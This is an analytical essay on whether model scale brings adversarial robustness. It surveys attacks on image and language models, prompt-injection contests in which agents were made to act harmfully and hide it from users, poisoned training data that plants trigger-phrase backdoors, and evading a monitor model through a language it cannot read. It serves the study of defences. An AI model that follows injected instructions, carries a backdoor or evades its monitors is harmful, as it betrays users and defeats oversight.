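One can read all this as refuting the scaling hypothesis. Kaplan, who helped to discover the scaling laws, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and some of the 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with under 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a common outside estimate, then GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶. Most of the 2026 Claude models would then have used less than half the compute of GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025 and is no longer close to the best. Kaplan thinks it is possible for a developer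 to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

Still, 10²⁶ operations is over 300 times what GPT-3 took, so a model trained with "under 10²⁶" could have used far more compute than GPT-3. The figure also applies to each training run separately. None of this implies that a model trained with today's methods and a hundredth of the compute would do as well.

The opposite reading is that post-training is another kind of scaling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes pretraining and reasoning as two complementary things to scale. On this view, o3 beat GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had scaled reasoning rather than pretraining. A defender of the hypothesis could point out that this view predates the result, since Branwen's essay already counted training on thousands of game levels as scale. Anthropic now does much the same by training its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning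 environments.

The two kinds of scaling also seem to depend on each other. tmychow cites open-source experiments in which reinforcement learning worked much better on models with more pretraining compute. The post also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying the company enlarged its early models because they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A model that never solves a hard problem earns no reward to learn from, but a better base model solves some hard problems at the start and can improve from there. The gains that the first reading credits to methods would then depend on size.

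Almost every improvement in AI uses more computation somewhere, so if all of it counts as scale, as in the second reading, no result could contradict the hypothesis. The strong form in 2020 was narrower, because it denied that each ability would need a new algorithm. GPT-4.5 was a larger network trained in the old way, and it did not acquire o3's ability to reason. Researchers had to devise a new training method to produce that ability, which supports the weak form.

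Reasoning training isn't a decisive objection to the scaling hypothesis, because it is a single, fairly general method that improved mathematics, science and programming together. The method required only one idea, and companies have been scaling it since.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the ways it is used distinguish the two forms more clearly. Some of it goes into experiments that look for better methods, which fits the weak form. The rest goes into synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which fit the strong form because they put more computation into the model itself. Anthropic has not published how it divides its compute between these uses.

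## Controlled experiments on model size and adversarial robustness

Loss and ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model handles inputs not designed to make it fail. Branwen also expected larger networks to be harder to trick. Researchers can test this by attacking models of many sizes in the same way and comparing the attacks' success rates. They did this first with image classifiers, the subject of Branwen's forecast.

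### Image classifiers

Scale clearly helps against image distortions that aren't designed to fool a particular network. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) examines classifiers that Facebook trained on about a billion images. They handled common distortions much better than earlier models did, but an attacker with full access to the networks could still fool them fairly easily.

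*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on altered images, including ones with patterned masks or random noise and artistic versions of the objects. The average attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Larger models tended to have more training data, so each figure probably includes some of the other factor's effect. The models also differed in design and data quality. One group nearly matched the best model but used about 155 times as many images. The alterations did not exploit any particular model's weaknesses, so they are a much easier test than a deliberate attack.

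The standard defence against deliberate attacks is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs paired with the correct answers. Researchers often test it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker may lighten or darken each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly after the attack.

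In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters under a range of settings. They fitted a power law to the best robust accuracy at each level of compute and got an exponent of only 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about 5 million times the compute.

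Debenedetti and colleagues' best network reached 60% robust accuracy, but other teams had already reached 71%, so the curve describes one set of training recipes better than it describes the limits of scale. They also could not reproduce a published result of 63.6% with what seemed to be the same set-up. They used at most a million synthetic images, and robust accuracy rose faster with compute when they included them, which suggests that a shortage of data limited the networks.

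Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, removed most of that shortage by generating up to 100 million synthetic images for networks of 6 to 316 million parameters. They fitted a formula like Chinchilla's, with an extra term for image quality, and found that a leading earlier network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its compute, as language models before Chinchilla had been. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, did about one percentage point better. With more compute, they raised the record from 71% to 74%.

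The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching humans at this task, which is sorting tiny pictures into ten categories, would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 50,000 times the common estimate for GPT-4's training. Larger networks do become more robust on this test, but far too slowly for scale to solve the problem with current training methods.

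The human comparison is less reliable. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 images that had fooled the best network, and on average got about 64% right. Assuming they would have got every other image right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted, sometimes by making them look like a different object. Leaving those out raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%. But three people are a tiny sample, and the comparison is biased in their favor because the attack had searched for changes that would fool the network, not people.

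### The test on language models

Howe and colleagues presented a much broader test of language models at the AI conference ICML in 2025. They mainly tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, but also Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. EleutherAI trained every size of Pythia on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is almost the only difference between the Pythia models.

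They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of its task. The six tasks were to decide:

- whether an email is spam (Spam)
- whether a film review is positive (IMDB)
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful (Helpful)
- which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful (Harmless)
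- whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch)
- which of two words is longer (WordLength)

The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. In a seventh test, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests.

The refusal test shows why the attack success rate leaves out inputs that a model got wrong before the attack. Without any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused about 56% of the requests and the largest about 98%. If every harmful answer counted, an attacker who did nothing would score about 44% against the smallest model and 2% against the largest. A small drawback of leaving out these inputs is that models are compared on different inputs. A weak model's correct answers are probably on the easier ones, so the comparison may make it look slightly more robust than it is.

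All the attacks added a short string of tokens, usually meaningless, to the end of the text. The simplest tried random strings until one worked. A much stronger one used the model's internal calculations to find replacement tokens that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. A third built the string token by token, using only the model's outputs. The attacks searched for a new string for each input, which makes them harder to resist than a single string that must work on every input.

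### Results without adversarial training

Before any adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On IMDB, the strong attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 124-million-parameter one. On WordLength, size made no clear difference. These results are consistent with the universal law of robustness, which gives only the minimum size needed for a smooth fit.

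Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the attack somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Robustness differed less between sizes than it did for Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models cover a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it synthetic, also contributed.

Some of the irregularity is chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the project, compared copies of the same model saved at different moments in the last 3% of pretraining. After identical further training, the copies differed a lot in how easily the attack fooled them. These differences could outweigh the effect of a twofold difference in size, and sometimes a tenfold one. The final study trained at least three classifiers of each size, but all those of a given size started from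 the same pretrained model, because EleutherAI had trained each size only once. The rise on Spam might therefore partly reflect a few unlucky pretraining runs.

More attack compute had a far more regular effect than more parameters. The success rate, p, roughly followed

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(C) + b

where C is the attack compute and a and b are constants fitted for each model and task. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so the odds grow as C^a. If a were 0.5, for example, four times the compute would double the odds, raising a success rate of 20% to 33%.

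To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by each model's pretraining compute. With the strong attack, increasing this ratio generally helped the attacker less against larger Pythia models on four of the six tasks. Model size made little difference on the other two, PasswordMatch and WordLength. With the token-by-token attack on Spam, increasing the ratio helped the attacker more against larger models.

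The refusal test was the only one in which every increase in size made the models more resistant. Alibaba had already trained these chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from such training. Their experiments with adversarial training support that explanation.

### Results with adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and the ordinary data. The attacks grew stronger as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

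Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because they use more compute on each example. For instance, a model ten times larger that needs half as many rounds takes about five times as much compute to defend.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the study's public data to calculate how much compute it took to bring the strong attack's success rate down to 10% for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method before looking at the results. The compute required grew roughly as a power of model size.

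| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost of defending a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

Pretraining a Pythia model ten times larger takes ten times the compute, but the compute needed for the defence grows more slowly. On Spam, the defence used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. A developer with enough compute to pretrain a large model can therefore easily add this defence, at least for a narrow task such as filtering spam.

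The true exponents may be higher. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, so the attacks in training strengthened more slowly for small models. This probably made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they did. Canale repeated the Spam analysis on the four smallest models, which shared one recipe, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher. Weak evidence also suggested that the compute needed for defense rises faster among larger models, in which case extrapolation would underestimate it.

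### Attacks that differ from the training

A defence is of limited use if it works only against the attack in the training data. Howe and colleagues first tested models against a different method of attack from the one used in training. Training against the strong attack protected models of every size from the weaker token-by-token attack, and larger models did not benefit more than smaller ones.

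Training against random strings gave much less protection, and the results on model size changed during the project. In the 2024 report, on models of up to about a billion parameters, only the larger ones got better at resisting the strong attack. In the final study, which used larger models and a revised training procedure, the small models gained more. The strong attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. In Canale's analysis, no amount of training on random strings brought that rate down to 10% for models of any size.

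Howe and colleagues then moved the attacker's string. When they put it 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it, although they ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

The 2024 report suggested that large models might learn a rule such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. Such a rule could work against an adversarial string near the end of the text but would be useless against one at the start. Branwen expected large networks to outgrow superficial shortcuts like this. A defender of the scaling hypothesis could reply that training did not reward anything better, since every attack in it came at the end. On that view, the remedy is more varied training data, and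 a larger model alone would not be enough.

### Attack compute against defence compute

Attackers and defenders can both use more compute, so Howe and colleagues compared how much each side gains from it. For each model size, they plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. Both scales were logarithmic, so the slope of the line shows how quickly the attacker's compute must grow, proportionally, as the defender's grows.

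At a slope of 1, when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must also double theirs to keep the same chance of success. At a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs only twice as much compute when the defender uses four times as much, and ten times as much when the defender uses a hundred times as much.

The measured slopes were below 1 at every model size, which means that attackers gained more than defenders from using additional compute. The slopes were lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. They don't show which side needed less compute overall. A defender runs adversarial training once to protect the model on every input, while these attackers had to run a new attack for each input they wanted to change.

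Howe and colleagues also noticed that the lines for larger models lay higher, meaning that an attack needed more compute when the defender used the same amount. A defender can therefore gain by moving to a larger model as well as by training the current one for longer. If a larger model and twice the defence compute together tripled the compute an attacker needed, for example, growth would favour the defender even though every individual line had a slope below 1. The researchers conclude that if the lines keep moving in this direction, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

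That conclusion is an extrapolation, and none of the models the researchers tested was large enough to confirm it. The largest Pythia model has less than half a percent of Kimi K3's total parameters. A coding error undercounted some of the attack compute for that model, which matters most to the trend, and the researchers had to correct some of its figures by hand. Part of the shift in raw operations is automatic, because an attacker has to run the model many times and a larger model takes more operations per run. Even if the trend continues, attackers may invent better methods, and larger models are more tempting targets because they can do more.

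The study is also limited because most of its tests involved classifiers choosing between two labels, while a chatbot can go wrong in many more ways. Adversarial training of the Qwen2.5 models stopped at 7 billion parameters. Adversarial training was also the only defence studied, although companies combine several, including separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Finding adversarial examples for training with less compute could make the slopes more favourable to defenders.

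### Follow-up studies from 2026

Newer tests on other models also show that larger models are not always harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines three reward models, which score chatbot answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. The three have 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and apparently received no adversarial training. Inserting extra sentences into the text fooled the larger models more often, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool across all the attacks.

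*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven open models from different families. The larger models tended to resist attacks better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With only seven models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12). Differences between developers were larger than the effect of size. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 18% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

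The benefit of size can also depend on the attacker's method. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to attack Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and succeed on half of the harmful requests. With the same kind of strong attack that Howe and colleagues used, the compute needed rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times larger. But the larger model was also harder to break, with the success rate after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%.

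A low-compute attack that put each request into a ready-made template succeeded 94% of the time on the largest model and 99% on the smallest. The compute it needed rose by a factor of only 2.8, partly because the total includes a judge model whose size stayed the same. Attackers can choose whichever method needs the least compute, so the larger model's resistance to the compute-intensive attack gave it little protection in practice.

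## Robustness of safety-trained and deployed models of different sizes

Most controlled experiments on language model robustness have tested small classifiers against computer-generated attack strings. Commercial chatbots and agents are much larger and are trained to refuse harmful requests, and the people who attack them change tactics when an attempt fails. Tests of these models are worse at isolating the effect of size but closer to real use.

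### Human attackers against three model sizes

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find its faults before someone malicious does. Anthropic ran an early test of whether larger models resist this better. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make chatbots say harmful things. They made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which one they were talking to. Each size came in four versions:

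- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a prompted model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 answers and offered the two that a second model, the judge, rated least harmful
- a model that had learned to write answers the judge rated highly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

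The researchers scored each conversation by the answer the judge rated most harmful. By this measure, only the RLHF models became clearly harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grew. The other three versions showed no trend. The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

Both measures have faults. The RLHF models were trained to get high scores from the same kind of model that later scored them, so the larger ones may have become better at getting high scores without improving as much at avoiding harm. Each was also trained with a scoring model of its own size, which probably gave the largest one the best feedback. The workers' ratings don't have this bias, but they are noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among all the raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance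 and 1 is perfect.

Rejection sampling, which chose among 16 answers from a prompted model, made models the hardest to break overall. The researchers thought this was partly because it favoured evasive answers. The RLHF version matched it only at 52 billion parameters. Making a prompted model nineteen times larger had no clear effect on its robustness, so rejection sampling helped more than the increase in size.

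These models are small by current standards, and safety training has changed a great deal since 2022. But Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in later tests, where only the chat models with refusal training became more robust with every increase in size.

### Public contests on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a web browser. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent instructions that override its rules. The attacker can type them directly or hide them in a web page or document that the agent will read.

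The security company Gray Swan AI ran a contest in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 leading models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

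The paper reports only a limited correlation between robustness and model size, capability or reasoning time. There is little evidence on size itself, because most of the companies don't publish parameter counts. The main example is GPT-4.5, which was not much more robust than GPT-4o, although the paper describes it as about ten times larger. OpenAI has not confirmed either model's size, but the comparison is still useful because GPT-4.5 is very probably larger and OpenAI did the post-training for both.

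The researchers measured capability by scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) calculates from the contest data that capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² of 0.097).

A second contest gave almost the same figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. This time a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31, but chance could easily produce this (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from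 about −0.7 to +0.3. Reliably detecting a correlation of this strength would take around 80 models, so neither contest rules out a modest benefit from capability.

Comparing models from the same company is more informative because their training is more alike. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes, but Opus is presumably the largest and Haiku the smallest. Haiku was also the only one of the three that reasoned before answering, which probably helped it if it had any effect. Among Amazon's models, however, Nova 2 Lite was more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier, even though Amazon uses "Lite" for small models and "Premier" for large ones. Newer training seems to have mattered more than size there.

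Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in the contest and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The difference exaggerates the improvement between generations, because contestants had designed some of the attacks for the older model and none for the newer one.

Even the lowest success rate gives limited protection. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. Successes in the contest did accumulate at a roughly constant rate. But real success rates should be lower, because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and real attackers usually can't. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI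 security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Effort spent on defence

The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. The institute found a general way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on one system and over 7 hours on another, released within six months of the first. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended categories of request, and the institute saw much less progress in others.

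Greater capability can help an attacker if the other defences don't improve with it. Companies often use a second, smaller model to monitor conversations for harmful content. If the main model understands a language or code that the smaller one doesn't, a user can hold a conversation that the monitor can't understand.

Companies have since automated much of the attacking. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) adds that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvement. Willison (2026) writes that training against prompt injection appears to make attacks much harder, but warns that 6,000 failed attempts on one system gave no guarantee. Statistically, 6,000 failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000 for similar attackers,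 but a more skilled attacker could do much better.

### Poisoned training data

An adversarial input exploits a weakness in a finished model, while a poisoning attack creates one during training through text that someone has planted in the data. The poisoned model can behave normally until a user includes a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. Larger models might seem safer because they train on more text, which makes a given number of planted documents a smaller share of the data.

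Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, half of them on about 20 tokens per parameter. In each model's training text they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught it to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

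The largest model was about 22 times easier to poison when measured by share of the training text. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smallest sizes, to separate the effect of size from that of extra text, left the result much the same. The number of planted examples was also the factor that mattered most when finished chat models were trained further, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

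One likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If so, the same efficiency helps them learn both useful skills and backdoors.

The experiment covers a narrow set of behaviours. Writing gibberish on cue is easy to learn, and a subtler backdoor might require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

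### More reasoning before answering

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that more pretraining compute has brought little or no robustness unless developers also used adversarial training. They cite a comparison by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining compute were less robust to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals). Zaremba and colleagues had better results with test-time compute when they let two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for different lengths of time, without training them against the attacks.

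In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. More reasoning often brought the attacks' success rate close to zero. For some attacks, the rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

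The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They then tried each successful attack at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

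Attackers needed twice as many attempts on average at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest. The three middle levels hardly differ, though, and each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

Extra reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. An attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. Attackers could also sometimes make a model reason less, which made it easier to fool.

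Later results are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust. But if an attacker can see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently makes the model less robust, presumably because it gives harmful content more places to appear. In the first agent contest, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. In the reruns after the second contest, reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%.

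*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for this variation. It finds that test-time compute adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for example because they have trained on attacked inputs. Differences in model size did not explain the results. On this account, reasoning helps a model apply its training to a new attack but can't replace that training.

### Superhuman Go programs

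The best Go programs play far better than any human, so they can help test whether language models, which still make ordinary mistakes, will become robust once they are capable enough. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversaries trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings.

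The adversaries win by steering KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, even though they are not good at Go. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) explains why Go should be one of the easier settings for achieving robustness. The programs already play far above human level, and because the game is a contest, learning to play well should also mean learning to resist an opponent. The study tested three defences. One withstood the original attack, but after the researchers trained the adversary further, using 8% of the compute that the defence had taken, the adversary won again with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

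Neither study mainly compares network sizes, so a much larger Go network might do better. But the results are strong evidence that a program can play far better than humans in ordinary games and still have a fault that humans can exploit.

### What robustness says about the strong hypothesis

If the strong hypothesis is right, larger models should eventually stop making the mistakes that remain. Adversarial inputs look like a counterexample. Researchers have known about them for over a decade, and networks have grown enormously in that time, yet contestants in 2025 bypassed the safeguards of every leading model they attacked. GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o. Go programs are also vulnerable even though they play at a superhuman level, so the usual explanation, that models aren't capable enough yet, doesn't apply to them.

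A defender of the hypothesis can more convincingly reply that training never covered these attacks. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a copy of KataGo would rarely try a strategy that looks terrible by normal standards. Branwen's version of the hypothesis requires varied data as well as larger networks, so the remedy would be to train against a wider range of opponents. OpenAI is trying something similar for language models with its automated attacker.

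This reply would be more convincing if training against one attack protected a model from similar ones. In Go, a slight variation on the attack was enough to beat the network again after it had been trained against the original. If every variation needs its own training data, the network has not learned to generalize in the way that scale was supposed to make possible. The evidence so far therefore counts against the idea that size alone will remove the flaw, but it doesn't show that larger models would still have the flaw if they were trained on much more varied attacks.

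One can also argue that robustness has nothing to do with the scaling hypothesis. Scaling laws predict the average loss on ordinary text, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. With GPT-3's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. If only one string in 10⁴⁰ fooled a model, an attacker would still have about 10 million to choose from, but ordinary users would almost certainly never type one, and they would have no measurable effect on the average loss. Being fooled is also compatible with general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and confidence tricks.

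This defence works for the claim about loss, which no adversarial test could refute. It is less convincing for the strong hypothesis, because Branwen expected robustness to come with scale as large networks stopped relying on superficial cues, and a spam filter that gibberish can fool evidently still relies on them.

The comparison with people also has limits, because a person who falls for a trick can learn from it. As a reader commenting on Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* points out, a released model's parameters are fixed, so an attack that works keeps working until the developer changes them. An agent that reads emails and web pages written by strangers routinely encounters hostile text, so it is less capable at its job if it can't cope with such text.

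A more favourable interpretation is that size helps models learn to be robust, even though it doesn't make them robust by itself. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same level of robustness. The RLHF models of 2022 and the Claude models of 2025 fit this pattern, although the RLHF result depends on a biased judge and the sizes of the Claude models are undisclosed.

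*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by giving each one solved examples in its prompt, with up to half deliberately mislabelled. Models with more capacity generally tolerated more wrong labels, though a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Some of this tolerance is misleading, because on a simple task, such as judging whether a text is positive, a model can ignore the examples and rely on what it already knows. The trend was clearest on a safety task, where models had to learn from the examples.

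This interpretation has several difficulties. Howe and colleagues found that large models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it. They may have needed fewer examples partly because they had less to learn. Fast learning can also help an attacker. It may explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the larger models. Howe and colleagues also cite research by Anil and colleagues in which filling a prompt with examples of bad behaviour often worked better on larger models.

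*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. A larger model might learn more from each distinct attack, but it can't make up for a lack of variety in the collection.

Despite these difficulties, this interpretation fits the evidence best. It is closer to the weak hypothesis than to the strong one, because larger size helps only after developers add a method that trains for robustness, such as adversarial training or RLHF. Adversarial training has so far protected models mainly against attacks that resemble the ones they trained on, whereas reasoning training improved several abilities at once. This difference weakens a possible defense of the strong hypothesis, which is that adversarial training is one general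 idea, like reasoning training, and that scale can provide the remaining robustness.
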